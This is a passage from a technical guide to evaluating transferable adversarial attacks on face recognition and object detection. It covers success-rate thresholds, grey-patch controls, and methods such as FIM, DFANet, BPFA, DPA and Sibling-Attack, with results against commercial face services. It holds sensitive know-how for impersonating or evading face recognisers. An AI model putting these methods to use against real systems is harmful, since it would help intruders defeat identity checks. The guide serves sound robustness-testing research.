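| Pair | Score before | Score after | Result at 0.30 | Result at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.52 | success | success |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.41 | success | success |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | removed | success |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.22 | failure | failure |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.36 | success | failure |
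| 6 | 0.17 | 0.47 | success | success |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.28 | failure | failure |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.44 | success | success |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.31 | success | failure |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.39 | success | failure |

At 0.30, pair 3 matched before the attack, so nine pairs remain. The attack succeeds on seven of them, an ASR of 78%. At 0.40, no pair matched beforehand, and the attack succeeds on five of the ten, an ASR of 50%. Both columns use the same images and victim.

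The two rates also have different denominators. To isolate the effect of the threshold, the tester can drop pair 3 from both columns, which leaves four successes out of nine (44%) at 0.40.

Some benchmarks keep such pairs. Tong and colleagues define success as one minus the system's accuracy, so a photograph that the system already got wrong counts as a successful attack. This adds little to the ASR when the recogniser is accurate, but the error rate on unaltered images should always appear next to the ASR.

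Real systems show the same dependence on the threshold. Zhong and Deng made impersonation examples on three surrogates trained on CASIA-WebFace and submitted them to Face++, a commercial face recognition service. For each pair, the service returned a similarity score and its own thresholds for three values of FAR. The attack's success rate was 51.9% at a FAR of 0.001%, 67.2% at 0.01% and 80.5% at 0.1%.

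Changing the threshold therefore moved the result by 28.6 percentage points, while adding DFANet, the paper's own method of varying the surrogate, moved it by 2.6 to 4.8 points. The threshold can also change which surrogate looks best. Surrogates trained on MS-Celeb-1M did slightly better than those trained on VGGFace2 at the strictest setting (68.5% against 67.2%), but worse at the loosest (83.6% against 86.5%). These figures describe the service as it was in 2020.

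### What RobFR standardised

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides a common test for face recognisers, covering 15 ordinary models, nine defended ones and two commercial services. The same face detector prepares all the crops. Each of the 15 ordinary models serves in turn as the surrogate, with the others as victims. The transfer tests cover both dodging and impersonation, run iterative attacks for 100 steps, and let each pixel value change by up to 8. A second version instead limits the root-mean-square change across the image to 4.

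For each pair, RobFR also searches for the smallest change that achieves the attack's goal, and it reports the median. Counting the pairs that fall below each budget gives the curve of success against budget. Yang and colleagues did this for white-box attacks, and the median for ordinary models was mostly between 1 and 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. In the transfer tests, adversarial examples transferred easily between models with related architectures, and small networks built for phones were the easiest to fool.

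RobFR gives each model the threshold that classifies the LFW pairs most accurately, instead of using a fixed FAR. This suits a comparison of models better than a security test. The ArcFace model gets 99.5% of the pairs right, so it makes about 30 mistakes. If half of these are false matches, its FAR is around 0.5%, five times the rate that Zhong and Deng allowed.

Such lenient thresholds may explain an odd result. Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging, but in their white-box tests with momentum, impersonation needed the smaller change on 14 of the 15 models. For ArcFace, the median change was 1.25 for impersonation and 1.62 for dodging. RobFR's thresholds run from 0.16 to 0.46 when converted to cosine similarity. Two strangers usually score near zero, so when the threshold is low, an impersonator has to raise the score much less than a dodger has to lower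 it. At a FAR of 0.001%, impersonation could well need the larger change.

### Detection: average precision and success per object

Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real objects that it finds. A box is right if it has the correct class and overlaps the true box enough, often with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, as *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) explains.

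The mean, mAP, usually averages AP over the object classes. Many papers also average over ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives much lower numbers for the same detector. Nguyen and colleagues note that definitions differ between papers, so a test report has to state its own. Because the same design can start from different mAP scores in different software libraries, they compare attacks by the percentage of the clean score that is lost:

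$$\text{relative drop} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{adv}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{clean}}\right) \times 100\%$$

AP covers every confidence threshold, but a deployed detector uses only one. Suppose an attack lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.55. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the pedestrian, yet AP may fall because some false boxes now rank above the correct one. An operator who wants to know how many pedestrians the detector misses because of the attack needs the per-object ASR that Chow's team used, which is the share of detected objects that the attack hides. Like the ASR for faces, it depends on a threshold, which the report should state. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because each paper defines success differently.

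### Was it the pattern or the covering?

A patch of any pattern can hide a person by covering part of them, so the control is a plain grey or random patch of the same size in the same place. In the invented example below, two detectors each find 100 people in the clean images.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AP, clean images | 60 | 60 |
| AP, grey patch | 52 | 41 |
| AP, adversarial patch | 38 | 38 |
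| People hidden by the grey patch | 20 | 45 |
| People hidden by the adversarial patch | 50 | 50 |
| People hidden by the adversarial patch but not by the grey one | 32 | 7 |

Without the grey patch as a control, the two detectors look equally vulnerable, since both lose 22 points of AP and miss half of the people. Comparing against the grey patch shows that the adversarial pattern accounts for 14 of those points in detector A but only three in detector B. Detector B mostly struggles because the patch covers part of the person, which more training on partly hidden people might fix.

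Subtracting one success rate from the other gives 30% for A and 5% for B. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that subtraction can understate the pattern's effect when the grey patch alone hides many people, since the adversarial patch then has fewer left to hide. It proposes a conditional ASR, which counts only the people whom the detector still finds under the grey patch. The conditional ASR is 32 out of 80 (40%) for A and 7 out of 55 (13%) for B.

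Results from the same framework show that the grey control matters most for the models that draw the tightest boxes. Covering the middle of a person disturbs a tight box enough to fail the overlap test, whereas a loose box still passes. A raw success rate would therefore make models with more precise boxes look more vulnerable to the attack.

Several patch studies include a control of this kind. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025), random patches lowered the AP of the detector YOLOv5-M from 99.0% to 92.7%, while adversarial patches lowered it to 38.5%. The ASR was 7.1% for random patches and 54.1% for adversarial patches. Covering alone clearly explains little of that result, but the test was white-box, so it did not measure transfer. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) likewise finds that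 control patches generally do less damage than optimised ones. Bayer and colleagues covered the same area with several shades of grey, which is sensible because a single shade might blend into the clothing or the background.

When an attack changes the whole image, the matching control is random noise within the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues included this control when they made images with an ensemble attack and tested them on detectors the attack had not used. The attack cut the mAP of DETR by 16.6%, and random noise cut it by 5.5%, a third as much. On one version of Grounding DINO, a recent detector trained on both images and text, the attack cut mAP by 4.1% and noise cut it by 2.5%, more than half as much.

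### A table with a missing column

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested patched images that also contained natural noise, such as the grain of a poor camera. They used patches that other researchers had optimised on three image classifiers, so any effect on a detector has to transfer to both a new model and a new task. The table gives their mAP scores on images from COCO, a standard detection dataset.

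| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

Kumar and Agarwal read the last column as evidence that the combination of patch and noise transfers to detectors. But the table has no column for noise alone, which also makes detectors worse. On Faster R-CNN, the patch lowers mAP by 3.26 points, and adding noise lowers it by another 12.73. If noise without a patch also lowers mAP by about 12.73 points, to 24.15, then the two effects add up and the noise does not make the patch more harmful. (The threshold is 22.9 when comparing proportions instead of points.) Only a noise-alone score clearly above the threshold would show that noise makes the patch more harmful.

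The patch column lacks a control too. The drop of 3.26 points is 8.8% of the clean score, and a plain patch of the same size might cause much of it. So the table shows that detectors do badly on noisy, patched images, but not that the adversarial pattern causes the damage.

The paper's classifier results are somewhat better evidence for an interaction between the patches and the noise. On ResNet-18, the patches' success rate rose from 46.1% to 78.3% when the images also had Gaussian noise. Success seems to require more than a wrong answer, because accuracy and success on the patched images without noise add up to only about 76%, not 100%. If it means that the classifier gave the label the patch was made to produce, noise alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Even so, the paper could easily have included results for noise alone, and a reader who finds two changes tested together should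 check whether each was also tested separately.

### Comparing one attack with another

Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks do no better than established baselines when tested under the same settings. Part of their remedy is to compare methods only within a class and to test separately how well a method combines with those from other classes.

They also recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before trying them on the victim. During an attack with steps of 1.6, a pixel can take a value such as 121.6, which must be rounded to fit in a standard 8-bit image file. Many studies pass the unrounded values straight to the victim, which an attacker who submits a file can't do. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, while JPG compression also discards fine detail, which may include much of a small perturbation. The better choice is whichever format the deployed system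 receives.

Old model weights can also distort a comparison. Torchvision, a popular software library, now offers ResNet weights trained on more heavily varied images, and models using them resist attacks better. Wang and colleagues advise using the updated weights, since attacks that succeed against the old ones may fail against the new ones.

Finally, a result should include the attack's computing time, which varies widely between attacks. On Faster R-CNN, Nguyen and colleagues measured about 4 seconds per image for ten iterations of TOG and about 32 seconds for ten iterations of EBAD, an ensemble attack. The number of steps should also be reported, because it affects computing time and, for some attacks, success. When Zhong and Deng raised it from 13 to 1,500, the success of their basic and momentum attacks hardly changed, but attacks that also transformed the image at random kept improving.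 A short test would have underestimated the benefit of the transformations, and an attacker who works offline has time for the longer run.

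## Face recognition: attacking the embedding instead of the label

After fixing the pairs, budget and threshold, a tester needs a loss to optimise on the surrogate. For a face recogniser, this loss is usually the distance between two embeddings.

### The loss and one step of the attack

Let $F(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, scaled to length 1. To impersonate the person in a target photograph $x^{tar}$, the attacker solves

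$$\min_{x^{adv}}\; \lVert F(x^{adv}) - F(x^{tar})\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

To dodge, the attacker replaces the target with another photograph of the same person and maximises the distance instead. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2-2s$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity, so lowering the distance is equivalent to raising the cosine similarity. A cosine threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a distance of 1.18.

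Zhong and Deng put this loss into I-FGSM, which gives the feature iterative method (FIM). One step of an impersonation attack is

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_t + \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x^{adv}_t)\big)\Big\}, \qquad J(x^{adv}_t) = -\lVert F(x^{adv}_t) - F(x^{tar})\rVert_2$$

For dodging, $J$ loses its minus sign. The attacker computes the target's embedding once. Each step then needs one forward and one backward pass, and moves each pixel value by 1 within the budget. (Anyone working from the paper should follow its algorithms, because the displayed loss formulas have the two signs swapped.)

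In a dodging attack, if the reference is the same photograph being attacked, the two embeddings start out identical and the gradient gives no direction. Using another photograph of the same person as the reference avoids this, as does making a slight random change to the attacked photograph before the first step.

### Labels against embeddings

Zhong and Deng compared this feature attack with a label attack, using four ResNet-50 recognisers that differed only in their training data. The target person may not be in the surrogate's training set, so the label attack first finds the person in that set whom the surrogate classifies the target as, then raises that person's probability. Both attacks ran for 13 steps on the same 10,000 pairs, with a budget of 10 and thresholds at a FAR of 0.1%. Each cell gives the percentage success rate of the label attack, then that of the feature attack.

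| Surrogate's training set | Victim: WebFace | Victim: IMDb-Face | Victim: VGGFace2 | Victim: MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | – | 2.00 / 11.10 | 1.25 / 7.29 | 1.17 / 4.95 |
| IMDb-Face | 4.03 / 30.90 | – | 2.34 / 15.67 | 2.27 / 12.71 |
| VGGFace2 | 31.92 / 65.95 | 28.00 / 53.90 | – | 16.01 / 32.24 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 15.20 / 36.43 | 18.34 / 37.57 | 11.65 / 25.19 | – |

The feature attack succeeded more often than the label attack in all twelve pairings, by a factor of 1.9 to 7.7. The VGGFace2 surrogate had probably already learned many of the faces to impersonate, which is the best case for a label attack, but the label attack still succeeded only about half as often as the feature attack.

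The choice of surrogate matters even more than the choice of loss. A label attack from the surrogate trained on VGGFace2 outperforms a feature attack from the one trained on CASIA-WebFace on both victim models that were tested with both surrogates.

Taking many steps also helped. Averaged over the twelve pairings, the feature attack succeeded 13.1% of the time with one step and 27.8% with 13 steps. On ImageNet classifiers, however, untargeted I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM. The difference in goals may explain this, since impersonation requires reaching one particular region of the embedding space, and a single straight step rarely gets there.

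### Why embeddings carry over

Zhong and Deng suggest that label attacks suffer from inaccurate labels and the large number of classes, while different models' embedding spaces have more in common. If the target is missing from the surrogate's training set, the label attack aims at a lookalike, and a victim model trained on other people has no class for that lookalike.

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) provide direct evidence for the second half in *Canonical Face Embeddings*. They took ten recognisers with various training sets, architectures and losses. For each pair of models, they fitted one matrix to convert the first model's embeddings into the second's, then compared the converted embeddings with the second model's own. At a FAR of 1%, individual models accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average. When the embeddings came from two different models, the average was 95% with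 an unrestricted matrix and 91% with a pure rotation.

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found the same with newer models. They used ArcFace embeddings to search a gallery of embeddings from AdaFace, a network with different training data and a different loss. On LFW, the top match was the right person 0.20% of the time without a rotation and 99.62% of the time with a rotation fitted on other people. The rotation worked less well when pairs had to pass a similarity threshold. On a set of frontal celebrity portraits, the rotated search still found the right person 98.5% of the time, but only 68% of genuine pairs passed at a false match rate of 1%.

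If a rotation mapped one model's embeddings to another's for every possible image, any example that fooled one model would fool the other at the same threshold, because rotations preserve every cosine. The transfer rates in the table are only 5% to 66%, so the correspondence must weaken on images an attacker has altered. Shared geometry on ordinary photographs makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

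### Impersonating without dodging

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) find in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that impersonation attacks produce many multi-identity samples, meaning faces that match two people. In one test on LFW, they used random resizing to make impersonation examples on the recogniser IR152. On IR152 itself, 95.4% of the examples no longer matched the attacker, compared with 5.8% on FaceNet and 0.2% on the small network MobileFace.

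Their explanation is that the attacker's example must cross two boundaries, into the target's region and out of the attacker's own. With full access to the model, the attack crosses both. An unseen model has its boundaries in different places, and an example that only just enters the target's region in that model usually remains inside the attacker's.

The obvious remedy is to put both goals into one loss:

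$$L = \lambda\,\lVert F(x^{adv})-F(x^{tar})\rVert_2^2 - \lVert F(x^{adv})-F(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The weight λ sets how much impersonation counts relative to dodging. The two goals compete for the same pixels, so Zhou and colleagues try to give each its own space, in three stages:

1. **Priming.** Minimise $L$ to get an ordinary adversarial example.
2. **Pruning.** Rank all entries of the perturbation by size and reset the smallest ones, say 20%, to zero. The bound on how much an entry can affect the embedding grows with its size, so the small ones should matter least.
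3. **Restoration.** Minimise $L$ again with a smaller λ, which favours dodging, but change only the entries that pruning has freed.

The table gives success rates in per cent on LFW, with MobileFace as the surrogate, a budget of 10 and thresholds set at a FAR of 0.1%. The last column is an average over unseen models.

| Attack | Dodging, IR152 | Dodging, FaceNet | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
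| Impersonation loss only | 2.2 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Combined loss | 3.9 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Combined loss, random 20% removed | 0.6 | 4.4 | 15.1 |
| Combined loss, smallest 20% removed | 3.4 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| All three stages | 5.4 | 32.5 | 26.3 |

Removing the smallest entries barely weakens the attack, whereas removing random ones ruins it, so the ranking works. But more than half of the improvement in dodging comes from the combined loss alone. In the paper's control, simply continuing the attack did not do as well, but the weight on impersonation also went up from 6 to 12, when by the paper's argument it should have gone down. It is therefore unclear how much the pruning adds beyond shifting the emphasis towards dodging.

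Even with all three stages, the dodging success rate stayed below 38% on every unseen model in the paper's main comparison. The paper counts dodging and impersonation successes separately, so the rates don't show how often one image achieves both on the same model. A tester worried about an intruder passing as a colleague without being recognised should count the images that do both.

### Adding a related task

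Face recognisers learn from identity labels alone, but their embeddings also reflect visible traits. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) examined five recognisers using 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as eyeglasses. For a large majority of attributes, embedding distances between people who shared the attribute differed measurably from those between people who didn't.

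*Sibling-Attack* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023), published two years earlier, exploits this link using a surrogate with one shared encoder and two branches, one for recognising the person and one for recognising attributes. Each branch has its own feature-level loss, one minus the cosine between the altered face's features and the target's. The attack takes several steps on one branch, then one step on the other. That last step also adds, with a small weight, the second branch's gradients at the intermediate images, which keeps the two tasks from pushing the image back and forth.

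The success rates below are percentages for impersonation on 1,000 LFW pairs. They are high for every method because the budget was 40, four times that of Zhong and Deng. The Face++ and Microsoft results are for those commercial services as they were when the paper appeared.

| Surrogate | IR50 | ResNet101 | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 43.4 | 13.1 |
| IR152 and FaceNet | 75.8 | 78.2 | 46.7 | 19.1 |
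| IR152 and IRSE50 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Recognition and attributes, losses averaged | 80.9 | 92.2 | 69.8 | 37.2 |
| The same with a shared encoder | 97.6 | 96.8 | 77.4 | 45.4 |
| The same with alternating steps | 98.3 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 |
| Full Sibling-Attack | 98.7 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 59.3 |

Adding an attribute model alone gives mixed results, and on IR50 it does worse than adding a good second recogniser. The improvement comes from the shared encoder on the two research models and from alternating the steps on Face++. The choice of face task also matters. On IR50, replacing attributes with landmark detection gave 52.0%, and replacing them with face parsing, which labels the regions of a face, gave 71.8%, both below what IR152 achieves by itself.

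Li and colleagues report average improvements of 12.61% on research models and 55.77% on commercial ones, relative to the best competing method's score. In percentage points, the gains are 10.8 and 24.7. Half of the comparisons pair IR152 with FaceNet, which adds little or nothing on the research models. Against the stronger pair, IR152 and IRSE50, the gains shrink to 5.1 points on research models and 19.9 points on commercial ones, though the latter is still large.

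### Spreading the attack over the whole face

Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, observe that different recognisers rely on different parts of a face. They mapped how strongly the similarity score depends on each region in the middle layers of several networks, and the maps differed between models. This could explain why attacks don't transfer fully even between models with shared geometry. In an ordinary photograph, the eyes, nose and mouth all match the same person, so models that weigh them differently still agree. An attack that mostly alters the features one surrogate relies on makes the models disagree.

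The maps also shift during an attack. As noise obscures the features that a surrogate prefers, its score comes to depend on others. The attention-aggregated attack makes use of this in two passes. The first runs MI-FGSM for $N$ steps and, at each intermediate image $x_k$, records the gradient of the similarity $D$ with respect to the middle-layer feature maps $h$. The sum of these gradients is a set of fixed weights:

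$$I = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial D(x_k, x^{ref})}{\partial h(x_k)}$$

$x^{ref}$ is the photograph that the recogniser compares with the altered face. The second pass starts again from the clean photograph and, for dodging, lowers the sum of $I \odot h(x^{adv})$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Because the weights $I$ are fixed, this pass attacks every recorded feature at every step, whereas MI-FGSM attacks whichever features matter at the current step.

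With a budget of 8 and 3,000 LFW pairs, the method beat MI-FGSM in all twelve source-target pairings of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The average gain was 5.7 points for dodging and 4.8 for impersonation. For attacks transferred from FaceNet to ArcFace, the dodging rate rose from 45.4% to 53.2% and the impersonation rate from 23.9% to 31.9%. Adding random resizing raised these rates to 67.7% and 41.5%.

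These gains are solid but modest, and older additions to MI-FGSM can help more. With MobileFace as the surrogate, ResNet50 as the victim and a budget of 4, MI-FGSM dodged recognition 31.3% of the time and the attention-aggregated attack 36.7%. Adding random resizing, brightness-scaled copies and gradient averaging to MI-FGSM raised its rate to 47.3%, and combining all three with the attention-aggregated attack raised it to 55.0%. Li and Shao chose the noise budget for the first pass by comparing success on nine victim models, which may slightly inflate their method's results.

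### Disrupting face swaps through a recogniser

If recognisers share so much, an attack on their embeddings should affect other software that relies on such embeddings. Face-swapping models, which put the identity from a source photograph onto another person's picture, are a good test because those that work for any face have a module that extracts the identity.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents AIR, a method for protecting photographs from such misuse. AIR uses eight ArcFace recognisers as surrogates and no face swapper. It lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered faces, summed over the eight models. To do this, it adds a perturbation with a budget of about 5 and also artificially relights the face, a change the budget doesn't limit. An attack succeeds if a separate recogniser,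 given the swapped picture, fails to rank the source person first among 1,000 people.

The table gives success rates in per cent on three swappers. TAIG is an older transfer attack that Lyu and colleagues ran with both kinds of surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogates | Budget | MegaGAN | SimSwap | FaceShifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| TAIG | Two other face swappers | 13 | 51.0 | 23.2 | 20.1 |
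| TAIG | Eight recognisers | 5 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 46.3 |
| AIR, perturbation only | Eight recognisers | 5 | 44.4 | 21.1 | 36.6 |
| AIR, relighting only | Eight recognisers | – | 53.6 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| AIR | Eight recognisers | 5 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 81.1 |

The TAIG rows are the best evidence that embeddings are shared. Recognisers were much better surrogates than face swappers on two of the three victims, while using well under half the budget. Adding swappers to AIR's surrogates cut its success rate on MegaGAN from 79.6% to 50.2%.

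AIR's full scores are weaker evidence because relighting accounts for much of them. The ablation doesn't test random relighting of similar strength, so some of the effect may come from unusual light rather than from attacking the embedding. AIR also scored 90.2% on DiffFace and 97.0% on DiffSwap, both diffusion-based, but DiffSwap already lost the source's identity in 44.8% of swaps without any attack.

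The choice of recogniser made some difference on MegaGAN, where surrogates trained with the SphereFace, CosFace and ElasticFace losses reached 62% to 65%, compared with 79.6% for ArcFace. When Lyu and colleagues gave the images AIR had made using ArcFace directly to recognisers of the other three types, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered faces fell by about 0.98 on average, so the recognisers would treat the two photographs as different people.

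## Face recognition: varying the surrogate model

AIR attacked eight recognisers at once, but a tester may have only one good surrogate. They can still get some of the benefit of an ensemble by changing that network during the attack, or by training more versions of it. The perturbation δ then has to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\lVert F_\theta(x+\delta)-F_\theta(x^{tar})\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

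where each θ is one version of the surrogate and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over versions. Input transformations have the same kind of objective, except that they vary the picture instead of the network. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one version does badly on the rest, so the optimisation favours changes that work on most of them. Those changes are also more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen.

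Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a theory of ensemble attacks in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They split the transfer error into a part that depends on how well the example fools the surrogates, a part that depends on the surrogates' diversity, and a constant. They recommend using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and choosing simpler ones if the attack overfits. Making many versions of one network is easy, but making them diverse is harder because they start with the same weights.

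### DFANet: dropping random activations

Zhong and Deng based DFANet on dropout, a training technique that sets random activations (the numbers a layer passes on) to zero. Dropout normally stops a network from relying too heavily on a few of them during training. DFANet applies it during the attack, to a recogniser that has already finished training. Each step works as follows:

1. For every convolutional layer, draw a random mask of zeros and ones, and multiply the layer's output by it.
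2. Run the altered face and the target photograph through the masked network, and measure the distance between their embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient with the same masks in place, and update the image as in FIM, the plain embedding attack.
4. Draw new masks for the next step.

Unlike FIM, DFANet recomputes the target's embedding at every step, because the network keeps changing. The drop rate is the share of activations set to zero. If it is too low, the versions are nearly identical. If it is too high, they can no longer recognise faces and their gradients are useless. Zhong and Deng settled on 0.1 for ResNet-50 and 0.025 for the compact MobileNet. (Their formula makes this number the chance of keeping an activation, but their experiments treat it as the chance of dropping one.)

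The table shows the percentage of impersonation attacks that succeed when transferred from a ResNet-50 trained on CASIA-WebFace to a ResNet-50 trained on MS-Celeb-1M, with a budget of 10 and a FAR of 0.1%. Input diversity here means randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image at every step.

| Base attack | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| FIM | 4.95 | 25.82 |
| FIM with momentum | 14.52 | 58.85 |
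| FIM with momentum and input diversity | 50.22 | 64.00 |

Dropout adds 44 percentage points to the momentum attack but only 14 when the attack also uses input diversity, apparently because the two techniques have much the same effect.

The number of steps also matters. DFANet ran for 1,500 steps, while the FIM figure matches the one from the 13-step runs. This makes little difference for FIM, which hardly improves with more steps. The input-diversity baseline does improve, but the paper doesn't state how many steps it ran for. In a separate test with equal steps, adding dropout still helped in long runs but made the attack worse in short ones, presumably because short runs sample too few versions of the network.

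For 100 face pairs, Zhong and Deng also tracked the distance between the two embeddings during the attack. With FIM, the distance on the surrogate fell steadily. With dropout or input diversity, it fluctuated and ended higher than with FIM on the surrogate, but lower on three unseen models. With momentum, input diversity and dropout together, the distances on the surrogate and the victim models were almost the same. This is good evidence that the method works by reducing overfitting.

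Dropout works better with some surrogates than with others. The next table shows Zhong and Deng's results for each surrogate, averaged over three victims. All four surrogates were trained on CASIA-WebFace with the same loss and differ only in architecture.

| Surrogate | Momentum only | Momentum and dropout | Momentum and input diversity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 93.4 |
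| SENet-50 | 49.8 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
| Inception-ResNet | 30.8 | 55.6 | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| MobileNet | 26.6 | 51.5 | 75.8 | 83.0 |

Dropout worked better than input diversity with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but worse with the other three surrogates, by 24 points with MobileNet. A tester with a compact surrogate should therefore try input diversity first. Combining the two methods gave the best average result with all four surrogates.

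### BPFA: making the surrogate harder to fool

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2022) changes the surrogate to oppose the attack, whereas random masks change it without regard to the attack. The idea comes from ordinary training, where engineers improve a recogniser by including hard examples, such as photographs of identical twins. In an attack, the image takes the place of the model being trained and the surrogate takes the place of the data, so the equivalent of a hard example is a hard model, which the paper defines as a version of the surrogate with a higher loss on the same image.

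BPFA creates a hard model by adding small perturbations to the surrogate's feature maps. For impersonation, the attacker wants to minimise the loss $L$, the squared distance between the altered face's embedding and the target's. BPFA moves each feature map ω in the direction that increases the loss:

$$\omega_t \leftarrow \omega_t + \eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\omega}L_{t-1}\big)$$

Here η sets the size of the internal perturbation and $t$ counts the steps. The attack proceeds like this:

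1. Run the unaltered surrogate on the first image, compute the loss, and work backwards to get gradients for both the image and the chosen feature maps.
2. Update the image to lower the loss, and store the feature-map gradients.
3. Run the new image through the surrogate, adding the opposing perturbation to each chosen feature map on the way.
4. Compute the new loss and gradients, discard the old internal perturbations, and return to step 2.

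The internal perturbation at each step comes from the previous step's slightly out-of-date gradients, because computing fresh ones would take a second backward pass. Zhou and colleagues checked that the old gradients still raise the loss. When they perturbed the outputs of the convolutional layers, storing the gradients increased memory use by less than 1%.

The tests of BPFA used 1,000 LFW pairs, a perturbation budget of 10, a FAR of 0.1% and 1,500 steps. With IRSE50 as the surrogate and IR152 as the target, BPFA raised FIM's success rate from 27.3% to 50.3%. When FIM was already combined with momentum, input diversity and DFANet, the rate rose only from 68.2% to 71.5%. Across all twelve surrogate-target pairings of four recognisers, the average gain was 11.8 points for plain FIM and 2.6 points for the full combination. Excluding two pairings that were already near 99% raises the second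 average only to 3.1 points.

BPFA was more useful for dodging. For attacks transferred from FaceNet to IR152, it raised the full combination's success rate from 41.6% to 57.1% at a FAR of 1%.

The direction of the internal perturbation matters. When Zhou's team reversed its sign so that it helped the attack, transfer still improved in some cases, but by much less. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the features in any direction. For momentum combined with BPFA, with MobileFace as the surrogate, the paper reports the same three transfer rates on LFW and CelebA-HQ, two different face datasets. This looks like a copying error, so these results are best ignored.

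### DPA: training more surrogates

DFANet and BPFA each start from one set of trained weights. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limits how diverse the versions of the surrogate model can be. Its method, DPA, trains new networks of the same architecture before the attack begins.

DPA trains the surrogate's architecture twice on the face dataset BUPT-Balancedface, once from the published weights and once from random ones. Both runs start with a random classification head, since published recognisers often lack one. Each run lasts 35 epochs (passes through the dataset), and DPA saves checkpoints (copies of the network) after epochs 1, 6, 11, 16, 21, 26, 31 and 35. The 16 checkpoints and the original network give 17 surrogates.

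**Attack.** At each step, DPA transforms the image and runs it through all 17 networks, adding BPFA's opposing perturbations inside each one. It averages the 17 losses and uses the gradient of that average to update the image.

The early checkpoints recognise faces poorly but are useful for the attack. The table shows impersonation success rates (%) on LFW, with MobileFace as the original surrogate, a budget of 10, a FAR of 0.1% and 200 steps.

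| Surrogates | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MobileFace | 5.3 | 73.4 | 7.5 |
| Original and the last checkpoint of each run | 20.3 | 86.7 | 33.6 |
| All 17 networks | 35.9 | 91.3 | 67.9 |
| All 17 networks, full attack stage | 67.7 | 98.2 | 90.8 |

On IR152, the extra networks raised success from 5.3% to 35.9%, and the full attack stage raised it to 67.7%. Some of the second increase may come from the image transformation, which the attack stage includes along with the opposing perturbations. Input diversity alone raised FIM's success on the same victim from 5.3% to 18.4%. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues got a worse result when they removed only the opposing perturbations, so these do contribute, but the table doesn't show how much.

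Input diversity was the best of the eight competing attacks on all three victims. DPA beat it by 49 points on IR152 and 58 on FaceNet, but by less than one point on IRSE50, where input diversity already reached 97.3%. When each of the four recognisers served as the surrogate in turn, DPA beat the best competitor in all twelve surrogate-victim pairings on LFW, by 0.1 to 72 points. Results on a single victim could therefore greatly overstate or understate DPA's advantage.

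### Why DFANet scores 64% in one paper and 7% in another

In the DPA paper, DFANet succeeds on 7.0% of pairs against IR152, hardly better than FIM's 5.3%. Zhong and Deng's best result in the first table was 64.00%. Both papers use a budget of 10 and a FAR of 0.1%, but they differ in almost everything else.

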